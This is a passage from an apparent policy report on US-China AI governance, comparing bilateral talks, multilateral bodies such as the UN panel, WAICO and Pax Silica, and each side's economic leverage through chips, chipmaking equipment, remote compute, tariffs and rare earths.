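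The argument about incentives is harder to answer. Chinese writers also expect the dialogue to turn towards trade. In an earlier analysis, the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance predicted that it would cover export controls as well as model governance. Lu leaves open whether Beijing's new interest in safety is "strategic or opportunistic". It could well be both, since a government can fear a runaway model and also want better chips, and can raise both in the same meeting.

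### What would count as evidence of sincerity?

Speeches are weak evidence, because Xi would have reason to call for human control whether or not he meant to act on it. How officials behave in closed meetings is better evidence. Sheehan argues that a dialogue often shows whether the other side has thought hard about a risk. Officials who have tested for dangerous abilities should be able to explain how they did it and what went wrong. If the Chinese side wanted only chips, Sheehan would walk away.

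China's response to a setback, such as Washington's November move against overseas data centres, would be another sign of its motives. McGuire's account of them will look less complete if Chinese officials still come to the AI dialogue and work through the definition of an incident, and stronger if they suspend the talks until Washington relents. One cancelled meeting would prove little, though, since China has broken off contacts over many unrelated disputes.

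The best evidence that China takes AI safety seriously would be decisions that require sacrifices at home, especially on open-weight models. Arcesati notes media reports that Beijing may restrict access to some of them, but says it is unclear whether the motive is safety or fear that Chinese know-how will leak abroad. Safety would be the likelier motive if regulators withheld any model that failed a test for dangerous abilities from Chinese and foreign users alike. If they blocked only foreign users, they would probably be protecting technology.

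Most of these tests apply equally to the United States. American officials can also send specialists or only trade negotiators, and can choose whether to restrain their own companies. Once the incident channel opens, the best evidence from either country would be a prompt report of an embarrassing failure that the other had not yet discovered.

### What Washington says it wants

Trump has been clearer about what he opposes than about what he would accept. According to Stan, he told the United Nations General Assembly in September 2026 that the United States would reject any global mechanism to control AI. Two days later, just before meeting Xi, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that "our guardrail is the DOJ", the US Department of Justice. He presumably meant that prosecutors could use existing law against abuses.

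He took the same position in Shenzhen on 19 November. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) quotes him as telling the other leaders that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Earlier that month he had sounded more open to rules, saying "I don't mind guardrails" provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters's *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). The remarks are compatible if he would accept light rules that preserve the American lead, but he has not said what those rules would be.

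Bessent also puts the American lead first. Around the May summit he said that the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead", and spoke of putting American values into AI practices and then spreading them to the world. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance points out that his proposed protocol was aimed at non-state actors, which would leave both governments free to do as they liked. A Chinese sceptic could use this to turn McGuire's argument around and say that Washington uses safety talks to write the rules while it is ahead. Cai sees the attitude as bipartisan. According to the Center, she told the Chinese news site Guancha that three successive administrations had treated China as America's most important competitor in AI.

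Some American companies have gone further than their government. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown in AI development, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman also scaled back his company's work. But Amodei warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. Trump told reporters the same month that "whoever wins with AI wins".

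Xi sounds more cautious than Trump, but he is not asking for a slowdown either. At the White House he spoke of a "responsibility to develop and manage AI for good" (The Business Times, *'Under human control'*, 2026). At the Shenzhen meeting where Trump attacked regulation, Xi called AI and the digital economy "engines of innovation-driven growth" and urged other countries to use AI to upgrade their industries. Before the September talks, Trump claimed that China also wanted to leave AI where it is. That leaves out Xi's calls for new laws and international rules, but is close to the truth if it means neither leader wants to limit how capable AI becomes.

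### Which commitments does each side resist?

Neither government now resists talks. Washington was more reluctant than Beijing from early 2025 until the spring of 2026, and it remains wary of any forum that might lead to global governance. Beijing is more eager to meet and wants to discuss more subjects, including some that Washington would rather keep out.

Bessent expects the United States and China to share testing practices, and Cai would exchange much the same material. China would be hard to call the reluctant party on incident reporting, since the Chinese commentary account Yuyuan Tantian wanted stricter duties than those in the American think-tank proposal. Resistance begins when disclosure would let a rival look inside a model. Cai rules that out for Chinese models. Washington has not publicly offered it for American ones and, given its fears about Chinese copying, is unlikely to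 do so soon.

Limits on capability meet the most resistance. Trump rejects them openly. Xi has called for a "consensus-based global governance framework", but his Shanghai speech did not propose a limit on how powerful models may become. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that the value they place on AI in global competition makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". McGuire predicts that China would refuse a serious limit as long as it thinks it can catch up. Nobody has tested that prediction by offering a limit that would bind both countries, because Washington does not want to be bound. Trade leverage over China could therefore secure China's signature at most, and such an agreement would also need Washington's.

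## Could a multilateral body bring the two powers under common rules?

A forum with many members could make it easier for Washington and Beijing to accept rules, since neither would appear to be conceding to its rival. Governments have built several such forums for AI, but those that include both powers have produced no binding limits, and each of the two newest groupings excludes one of them.

| Body | Members | Powers | Main result so far | US and China |
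|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All UN members | Discussion | First meeting, July 2026 | Open to both, but Washington rejects global governance of AI |
| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 experts | Scientific advice | Appointment of its members, February 2026 | Experts from both; Washington voted against the appointments |
| AI summits | Invited governments and companies | Political statements | Declarations from Bletchley to New Delhi | Both signed in 2023 and 2026 |
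| REAIM summits on military AI | Governments that choose to attend | Political statements | Three non-binding texts | Both signed in 2023, neither in 2026 |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons | Parties to a 1980 weapons convention | Negotiation by consensus | Eleven guiding principles, 2019 | Both |
| ISO/IEC committee on AI | National standards bodies | Voluntary standards | Standard for managing AI, 2023 | Both |
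| World AI Cooperation Organization | 38 founding members | Council decisions on cooperation | Founding agreement, July 2026 | China only |
| Pax Silica | 24 by an American count in June 2026 | Political coordination | Supply chain declaration, November 2026 | US only |

### The United Nations and the AI summits

The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting for all member states, first held in Geneva in July 2026, according to China Economic Net's *Can China's AI governance experience travel?* (2026). Delegates can discuss rules there but cannot impose them. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity and summarise the evidence on AI's risks and benefits without prescribing policy.

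The United States opposed the panel. The General Assembly approved its members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against. China and many American allies voted in favour. Even so, the panel has both American and Chinese members, and its reports could help negotiators in the super intelligence dialogue, who still have to define what counts as a major risk.

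In Shanghai in July, UN secretary-general António Guterres called for mutually recognised standards on model testing, risk identification and liability, according to Caixin Global (2026). He also said that AI could not be left to "a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). But the UN cannot override Trump's refusal to accept any global mechanism, because only the Security Council can impose binding decisions on all members, and the United States and China can each veto them.

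The AI summits began outside the UN, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration there that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. China did not sign the ministers' statement in Seoul in 2024, although the Chinese developer Zhipu joined 15 other companies in making safety commitments. In 2025, China signed the Paris summit's statement and the United States refused. Both endorsed a broad, voluntary declaration in New Delhi in February 2026, but Michael Kratsios of the White House said there that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI.

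The summits have still been useful. The Bletchley summit led to the *International AI Safety Report*, and the British and American governments founded institutes to test models around the same time. But no summit text has stopped an American or Chinese company from building an AI system.

### Military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). In The Hague in 2023, about 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a call for responsible use. The United States endorsed a more detailed text in Seoul the next year, but China did not. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and neither the United States nor China did.

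This decline seems inconsistent with the understanding on military AI that Bessent reported nine months later, after the Shenzhen meeting. Perhaps both governments are more willing to make such a promise to the one rival they fear than to dozens of countries that do not threaten them. They may also prefer a short oral understanding to a text that other states helped write.

The UN has an older process under a 1980 convention on especially harmful conventional weapons. Its parties, which include both powers, have discussed autonomous weapons for over a decade. In 2019 they adopted eleven guiding principles, which keep humans responsible for decisions to use weapons but create no new legal duties. Since the parties work by consensus, any one of them can block a treaty. The United States has opposed a new binding instrument. China has supported a ban in principle, but only on weapons that humans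 cannot stop once launched and that meet other conditions. A ban that narrow might cover hardly any real weapon.

### Technical standards

Engineers from both countries already write rules together. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have a joint committee on AI, in which the American and Chinese standards bodies both vote. In 2023 ISO and the IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, which sets requirements for how a company manages its AI systems.

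Huawei obtained a certificate under this standard in March 2026. According to China Economic Net, the Swiss company SGS carried out the audit, and the certificate covers five core business groups and nearly 100 sites. A Chinese company at the centre of the chip dispute has therefore let foreign auditors check its procedures. This is consistent with Cai Cuihong's objection to intrusive audits, because auditors can check how a company manages AI without seeing a model's parameters. But a foreign government can't learn from the certificate whether a Huawei model could help someone make a pathogen.

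John Higgins, who chairs the International AI Governance Association, told China Economic Net that countries have largely converged on principles and now need to build on them. The remaining obstacles are practical, such as getting regulators to trust test reports from abroad. If the committee wrote a common method for testing dangerous abilities, Washington and Beijing could each adopt it without accepting the other's standard. But an international standard usually takes years to write, while developers release new frontier models every few months. Companies may also ignore a standard unless a government or a customer insists on it.

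### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has founded its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, together with a thirteen-point plan for global AI governance, according to the Carnegie Endowment. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). Eight more, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, signed at the end of the month (Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026).

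China's legislature voted to ratify the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported that WAICO had 38 founding members by then and that China was the first of them to approve the agreement. WAICO was not yet fully operational.

*After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, lists WAICO's first 37 members. They include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa, but not the United States, India, Japan or any European Union country. WAICO says it is open to any state, so no formal rule keeps the United States out. But the US administration voted against a UN panel of scientists, so it is unlikely to join a body based in Shanghai.

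A Council of members will make WAICO's decisions, and a Secretariat will carry them out. The Council can set up working groups and admit non-member states as observers, which would let American officials attend without the United States joining. SESEC lists three priorities: to help poorer countries build AI skills, to match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and to support the UN. WAICO is outside the UN system, as Caixin Global notes. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a communications body of mostly post-Soviet states, adds the harmonisation of technical standards to WAICO's functions. Neither list includes inspections, a duty to report incidents or limits on models, so WAICO's treaty has so far mainly created an organisation.

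Specialists disagree about what China wants from the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) describes a Chinese attempt to set global norms with the help of developing countries, backed by cheap and capable open-weight models. In *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of views published by the Bratislava think tank CEIAS, Michael Caster of the human rights group ARTICLE 19 argues that WAICO could matter without replacing other forums. He says it could make China's state-centred approach seem normal by training officials and setting standards, and its members could then promote that approach elsewhere.

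Veronika Blablová of the same think tank thinks WAICO mostly brings together projects that China already runs with individual countries, and that observers are wrong to see it mainly as a rule-maker. She expects it to help China more by providing a standing group of supporters at the UN and more places to use Chinese AI than by shaping principles. Her view fits the evidence better so far. China's concrete promises in Shanghai were training places, regional cooperation centres and a weather-warning system, none of which restricts AI developers.

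That could change if members asked for more. Blablová cites studies in which some leading Chinese models were easier to "jailbreak", or trick with prompts into ignoring their safeguards, than comparable Western ones. Countries that build hospital or banking software on those models would benefit from stricter testing, and Beijing could hardly call a request from WAICO's own members an American attempt to hold China back.

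### The American supply chain pact

The United States has put its effort into a coalition of partners. The State Department launched the coalition, Pax Silica, in December 2025 to compete with China over the supply chains behind AI, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed*. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who leads it, told Congress that the question was "who will control the industrial foundations that make AI possible", New India Abroad reports.

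In November 2026 the United States also signed the San Francisco Declaration with nine partners: Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. They agreed to treat protecting critical technology supply chains as a shared endeavour, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). 凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026) reports that the declaration covers chips, raw materials, parts, know-how, ports, power systems and digital platforms. The State Department proposed five working groups to follow up. But the signatories did not adopt a common list of controlled technologies or any binding joint limit on exports to China.

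Chinese officials objected at once. A foreign ministry spokesperson said that countries should not draw ideological lines in AI or form closed circles, and Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) accused the signatories of blockading the AI supply chain. The pact contains no rules for how developers test or control their models, so Chinese participation would not directly make AI safer. Its effect on a wider framework is indirect. It could strengthen American trade leverage by tying other suppliers to Washington, and it gives Beijing another reason to think that talk of AI security is really about containing China.

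A Chinese institute contrasts an open system around WAICO with American blocs built on export controls, according to PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*. Many governments are trying to avoid choosing between the two. India and the United Arab Emirates signed the San Francisco Declaration and also belong with China to the BRICS group of emerging economies. Kazakhstan is a founding member of WAICO, and its president has offered to host a regional office. In June, Helberg said Kazakhstan would also join Pax Silica, according to Tao's *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (2026).

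### Starting with Washington and Beijing

A wider framework could start with an understanding between the two powers that other countries then join. The two make the most capable models, so a rule that omits either of them misses much of the danger. Two governments can also agree on a text faster than 190 can, and they can keep technical details secret from everyone else. Supporters of this approach can point to the 2014 US-China climate statement, which came a year before the Paris Agreement.

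Some of what the two powers have agreed would be easy to extend to other countries. Britain, France and the United States made a pledge similar to the Lima statement in 2022, so Russia is the only permanent member of the Security Council that has not made one. A country such as Japan could join the incident channel by naming a contact office and using the same template for its reports. Neither step would require Washington and Beijing to renegotiate their own agreement.

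The main objection is that the two powers could agree on rules that suit them but harm others. If a protocol against terrorist misuse ended the release of open-weight models, for example, American companies that sell access to closed models would lose little, but developing countries would lose the cheapest advanced AI they have. Caixin Global reports that Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, used the recent Shanghai conference to ask for broader access to advanced models and computing power. By accepting such a protocol, China would also break the promise of open technology that it used to recruit WAICO's members.

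The understanding would also depend on a single relationship. A framework that other states had joined could still stall, as the Geneva talks did, if the two powers stopped talking to each other.

### Starting with other countries

The alternative is for a coalition of other states to write rules and draw the two powers in. Middle powers such as Canada, Japan, Brazil or the Netherlands, which have economic or diplomatic weight but cannot dominate the field, would be its natural leaders. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, argued in Davos in January 2026 that such countries should act together, and hoped that cooperation on AI would spare them a choice between great powers and giant technology companies. In November the Netherlands published the text of a joint declaration on frontier models, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), which says that no state,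 company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone.

The strongest argument for a coalition is that it need not wait for Trump or Xi. Governments can set conditions for any company that wants to sell in their markets, wherever it is based. The European Union already does so under its AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Australia plans six safety duties for frontier AI companies that want to operate there, according to EconoTimes, but has not set a date for the legislation. If a dozen large markets accepted the same test report, American and Chinese developers would have a commercial reason to produce it, and their governments would then have a reason to help write the test.

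Market rules do not cover military systems or models that a company uses only inside its own laboratories. A developer can also delay a release in a strict market and sell elsewhere, which costs it little if the strict market is small.

Middle powers could also withhold things that the two powers need. The Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, and South Korean companies make much of the memory that AI chips use. Gulf states have money and energy for data centres. Yet most of these countries rely on American protection, American chips or both, and several have just signed a supply chain pact with Washington. They can restrict sales to China with American approval, as the Netherlands and Japan have done, but they have never tried to restrict sales to American companies to obtain an AI rule. Beijing would see a coalition that could put pressure only on China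 as an extension of American policy.

This dependence is the main objection to starting with other countries, and the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines is a precedent for what could follow. In the 1990s, the UN weapons convention that now hosts the talks on autonomous weapons failed to produce a landmine ban. Canada and other states then negotiated one without the great powers and opened it for signature in 1997. More than 160 countries joined, but the United States and China never did. A similar AI treaty might shape opinion and protect its members' own citizens while leaving the leading developers outside it.

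The coalition would also have to hold together. France has been among Pax Silica's sharpest European critics, while Germany and the Netherlands joined it, according to Tao. WAICO's members want access to AI more than they want limits on it.

Which countries should go first probably depends on the subject. Only Washington and Beijing can set up an incident channel between them or agree on how to handle AI in a confrontation between their armed forces. Testing standards suit a wider group, because many countries can run tests and no single rival would own the method. Singapore and Switzerland could host joint tests or technical meetings that neither power would want to hold on the other's territory. Switzerland is due to host the next AI summit in 2027.

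Middle powers may have more influence inside the two rival groupings than in a new one. China was the first founding member to ratify the WAICO agreement, and Beijing badly wants the organisation to succeed, so Brazil, Indonesia or Malaysia could make their approval conditional on a working group for model testing. Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom could ask Washington to add frontier safety to the pact's five working groups. If both groupings then adopted the same ISO test, the United States and China would follow a common rule without signing an agreement with each other.

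## What economic leverage does each side hold?

A government has leverage when it controls something the other side needs and cannot quickly get elsewhere, and when withholding it would hurt the other side more. By that standard, America's most important sources of leverage are AI chips and the machines that make them, and China's is rare earths. Tariffs affect much more trade, but exporters can often find other customers.

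### AI chips

Chinese AI companies need more computing power than Chinese factories can supply. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Nvidia will produce roughly 25 times as much compute as Huawei in 2026. The article summarises a longer report by the research group Epoch AI, which forecasts that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips that year and Nvidia 5.9 million. The average Huawei chip is also much less powerful. Measured in Nvidia H100s, a chip from 2022, Huawei's output would equal 880,000 chips and Nvidia's 23 million.

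McGuire gives a figure of about 2 per cent, but compares China's output with the computing power of all American firms. Both figures describe a single year's production and leave out the chips already running in China, many of which are Nvidia's.

Satellite images also provide evidence of the gap in computing power. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia has the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. The estimate is based on how much power the buildings could use, calculated from the number and size of the cooling units in the images, and on which chips are probably inside, inferred from Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's chip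 sales. Of the other Chinese sites the paper reviews in depth, only two are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the campus will reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028, about an eighth of what Colossus 2 has today.

China has enough electricity that its companies could put foreign chips to work quickly, which makes those chips more valuable to it. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts over 24 gigawatts of data centre capacity in China, compared with 56 in the United States. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes how China's rapid construction of power plants could help it catch up.

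Withholding chips costs the United States fairly little. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). That equals about 4 per cent of Nvidia's total revenue in the same quarter a year earlier. The larger cost may come later, if Huawei uses a home market without Nvidia to become a competitor that can sell abroad.

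### Chipmaking equipment

China could escape its dependence on Nvidia by making better chips itself, so controls on chipmaking equipment matter more in the long run. Only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and American controls keep China from buying them. SMIC, which manufactures Huawei's chips, has to use older machines and repeat the printing steps to get fine enough patterns, which slows production and raises costs. Epoch AI does not expect China to have its own advanced machines until after 2030. Until then, it expects SMIC to fit about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips.

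Memory is the more urgent problem. An AI chip needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory to supply its processor with data. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before American export controls took effect in December 2024, but Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out this year. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 will use high-bandwidth memory made in China. If Huawei had to rely entirely on Chinese-made memory, its compute output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

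Washington doesn't control all of this equipment. Dutch and Japanese companies sell machines that American companies don't, and their governments have not matched every American restriction. According to Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, a bill in the US Senate would compel them to. Equipment controls also cost equipment makers more than chip controls cost Nvidia. In 2024, more than a third of sales at ASML and the American firms Applied Materials and Lam Research went to China.

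China probably needs chipmaking equipment most, but that is also the hardest thing for Washington to trade. Selling a lithography machine would give up much of the US leverage because the machine can make chips for a decade or more, whereas an AI chip is out of date within a few years and the buyer then needs another.

### Rented computing power

Chinese companies have also rented American chips in other countries, which the controls on physical exports did not prevent. Singapore-based Megaspeed, for example, provides them with computing power from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia. American authorities also suspect Megaspeed of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China.

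Washington's November rule against Chinese companies' remote use of advanced AI chips took effect on the 19th. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that anyone exporting these chips now needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. The threshold is roughly 760 H200s, far too few to train a frontier model. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by spreading a Chinese customer's work across several sites. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence.

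The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a high risk of diversion. It exempts many sales to American companies there. Tang reports that overseas data centres serving Chinese companies must identify their end users. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* had argued that without a requirement like this, Washington could not enforce its existing policies or know how China used its compute.

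This instrument could work quickly because it affects computing power that Chinese companies are using now. Much of the cost falls on countries friendly to the United States, which want the investment that data centres bring. Malaysia has said that it "will not allow itself to be used to get around export controls", but enforcement will depend on whether governments and operators cooperate and can spot a Chinese customer behind a shell company.

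The Commerce Department issued the rule, but the text was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The Treasury also leads the talks with China, so the officials most likely to bargain over the rule helped to write it.

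### Tariffs and American customers

The United States imported about $308 billion of goods from China in 2025 and exported about $106 billion there, according to the US Census Bureau. The United States therefore has more trade to tax than China does. A tariff can hurt Chinese factories within weeks, but it also raises costs for American importers and shoppers.

Chinese exporters have coped well so far. American imports from China fell by almost 30 per cent in 2025, yet China's trade surplus with the world rose to a record of nearly $1.2 trillion. Some of those goods probably reached the United States through other countries, but the record surplus suggests that China can replace many American customers. Future tariff threats will give the United States less leverage as China does so.

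Trump also has less freedom to impose tariffs suddenly than he had in 2025. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency-powers law he had relied on did not authorise tariffs. Other laws do, but most require an investigation first or limit the rate and duration.

The United States could also offer China more access to its market. It has already shut out most Chinese electric cars and telecoms equipment, so it can no longer threaten to do so, but it could let some back in. This might appeal to Beijing more than a lower tariff on toys, but American carmakers and security officials would object.

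### Rare earths

A few of the 17 rare earths go into the strong, heat-resistant magnets in electric motors, drones, missiles and hard drives. The International Energy Agency estimates that in 2024 China mined about 60 per cent of the world's magnet rare earths, refined 91 per cent and made 94 per cent of the strongest type of magnet. Refining is more concentrated than mining because the metals are so chemically similar that separating them takes many stages and produces a lot of toxic waste. A new mine in Australia or California does little to reduce dependence on China if its ore still has to be refined there.

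The rare earth trade is tiny compared with the damage its loss could do. The US Geological Survey put American imports of rare earth compounds and metals from all countries at about $170 million in 2024. Nvidia's sales to China in a single quarter were 14 times that. China can therefore stop a car factory abroad and lose very little revenue. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* reports that China's 2025 restrictions on licences for rare earths and magnets threatened production lines around the world.

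American officials have acknowledged how well this worked. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Nvidia's sales to China had to resume to restart shipments of key Chinese materials, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*.

Replacing China as a supplier of rare-earth magnets will take years. The American company MP Materials plans to expand its magnet production to 10,000 tonnes a year with a new plant due to start up in 2028, helped by a minimum price guaranteed by the US Defense Department. That would still be a small share of world output, and the heavier rare earths that help magnets withstand heat are harder to find outside China. But each time China restricts supplies, it gives governments and carmakers another reason to pay for alternatives, including those in Europe and Japan that are not involved in the dispute over AI.

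### China's market and farm purchases

Many American companies depend on Chinese customers. Apple made about $64 billion in sales in mainland China, Hong Kong and Taiwan in its 2025 financial year, and Tesla has one of its largest factories in Shanghai. Beijing can put pressure on such companies by opening an anti-monopoly investigation, delaying an approval or blacklisting them. The companies may then lobby Washington to back down. But this pressure would also put Chinese factory jobs at risk and frighten off other foreign investors.

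Farm purchases are smaller but politically sensitive. In 2024 China bought about half of America's soybean exports, worth $12.6 billion, largely from states that vote Republican. It can turn to Brazil, which already supplies about 70 per cent of its soybean imports, and in 2025 it stopped buying new American soybeans for months. It then agreed to buy at least 25 million tonnes a year from 2026 to 2028. China can offer or withdraw such purchases with little harm to itself, but American farmers cannot easily find another customer as large. Soybean purchases are therefore useful for obtaining a tariff cut, but Washington is unlikely to accept limits on American AI in exchange for them.

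### Why weak demand for the H200 matters

Beijing can also weaken American leverage by telling its companies not to buy American chips. Nvidia had delivered no H200s to China by late May 2026, more than five months after Trump said he would allow sales. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that in August Beijing was approving imports case by case, but most of each company's American-licensed allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

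AsiaOne reported that by November about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, and that several big Chinese internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. Nvidia then said it had stopped shipping the chips and had no current plans to resume, but did not explain why. An H200 performs about as many calculations per second as an H100, so the chips in Hong Kong have about two-thirds as much computing power as all the chips Huawei is expected to produce this year.

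Chinese officials can deter purchases of American chips without a formal ban. Rhodium Group describes how they can use cybersecurity reviews, lists of technologies in which China should be self-reliant, and environmental rules. A 2024 energy-efficiency standard technically ruled out Nvidia's H20, an earlier chip designed for the Chinese market, though officials did not have to enforce it to discourage buyers.

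H200 licences would give Washington little leverage if Beijing does not want the chips. If Washington offered the licences in return for a Chinese commitment to test frontier models, Beijing could answer that it was already turning the chips away. Washington would then have to offer something more valuable, such as a newer chip, and would give up more of its lead by doing so.

Chinese companies, unlike their government, seem to want the chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that developers will prefer Western chips for at least the next few years. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.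 Beijing is giving up a lot of computing power to protect Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers, probably because it fears that Washington could cut off supplies again.

If China refuses American chips, it may be holding out for a better offer as well as pursuing industrial policy. Rhodium Group points out that if Washington permits exports of stronger chips whenever Chinese chips improve, China can force further concessions by supporting Huawei.

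The United States may still have useful leverage despite weak demand for the H200. Beijing has let companies use some of their allowance abroad, and many already rent chips there. A licence for an overseas data centre under the November rule might therefore be worth more to China than another offer of H200s.

### How long will chip leverage last?

Those who expect the leverage to last point to how little compute China can make. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much high-bandwidth memory in 2028 as its Chinese suppliers provide, its output would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. The smuggled memory would cost over $40 billion, which Epoch AI calls implausible. On optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Huawei's output in 2030 would be 12 to 18 per cent of what Nvidia is likely to produce in 2028. McGuire argues that closing the remaining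 loopholes could widen the American lead in models from about eight months to 18 or 24.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that treating chips as a permanent chokepoint is outdated. Smugglers reportedly use third countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, and rising demand makes smuggling harder to stop. Developers can also get more from their chips with more efficient algorithms, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did with a model much cheaper than its American competitors. A country may also benefit more from spreading good models through its economy than from owning the best one. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* finds that American controls are a large part of why China has concentrated on cheap, near-frontier open-weight models.

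The eight-month gap is good evidence for the sceptics. If compute alone decided the race, a country that makes so few chips would be much further behind. But China's annual production understates what its developers can use, since they also have Nvidia chips that they bought, rented or smuggled. DeepSeek trained its best-known model, R1, on Nvidia chips that Chinese companies could no longer legally buy by the time the model became famous. The gap is therefore small partly because the controls have been leaky, and it does not show what would happen if they worked.

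Huawei's progress has also relied heavily on foreign parts. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, the chip that fills most of Horinger, found processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea. Rhodium Group reports that Huawei obtained the TSMC processors illicitly through two little-known Chinese design firms. Smuggling has helped sustain Huawei, but the company would have to smuggle far more to match Nvidia.

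More efficient algorithms let China reach any given capability with fewer chips, but they may not close the gap with the United States, because American companies with more chips can use the same methods. Export controls could therefore keep China behind without keeping it from building a dangerous model. As a result, they give the United States more leverage over a Chinese government that wants to catch up than over one that only wants models that are good enough.

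Huawei's software may improve faster than its hardware. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still had to go back to Nvidia. More recently, the Chinese delivery company Meituan said it trained a one-trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, and Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether this is technically plausible. Epoch AI thinks Chinese developers could help Huawei find and fix its software's weaknesses, much as American developers did for Nvidia. American controls speed this up by leaving Chinese developers fewer alternatives to Huawei. Chinese experts similarly argued in Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026) that pressure on Nvidia could hasten the move to domestic chips.

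China will probably remain short of compute until at least 2030. The bargaining value of chips could fall sooner, because it depends on what Beijing would give up to get them, and Beijing is already choosing to go without some.

### The instruments compared

In the table, speed means how soon the other side would feel the effect, and durability means how long the instrument is likely to remain useful. The ratings are rough judgements.

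| Instrument | Size | Speed | Cost to the user | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | | | | |
| AI chips | Large shortage in China, but Beijing is refusing H200s | Months | Low for now; may help Huawei later | Until about 2030, perhaps less as an offer |
| Chipmaking equipment and memory | Very large | Years for equipment, months for memory | High for equipment makers; needs Dutch and Japanese help | Until about 2030; selling machines would shorten it |
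| Remote access to chips | Probably large; total use unknown | Weeks to months | Moderate, mostly for data centres in friendly countries | Uncertain; depends on enforcement |
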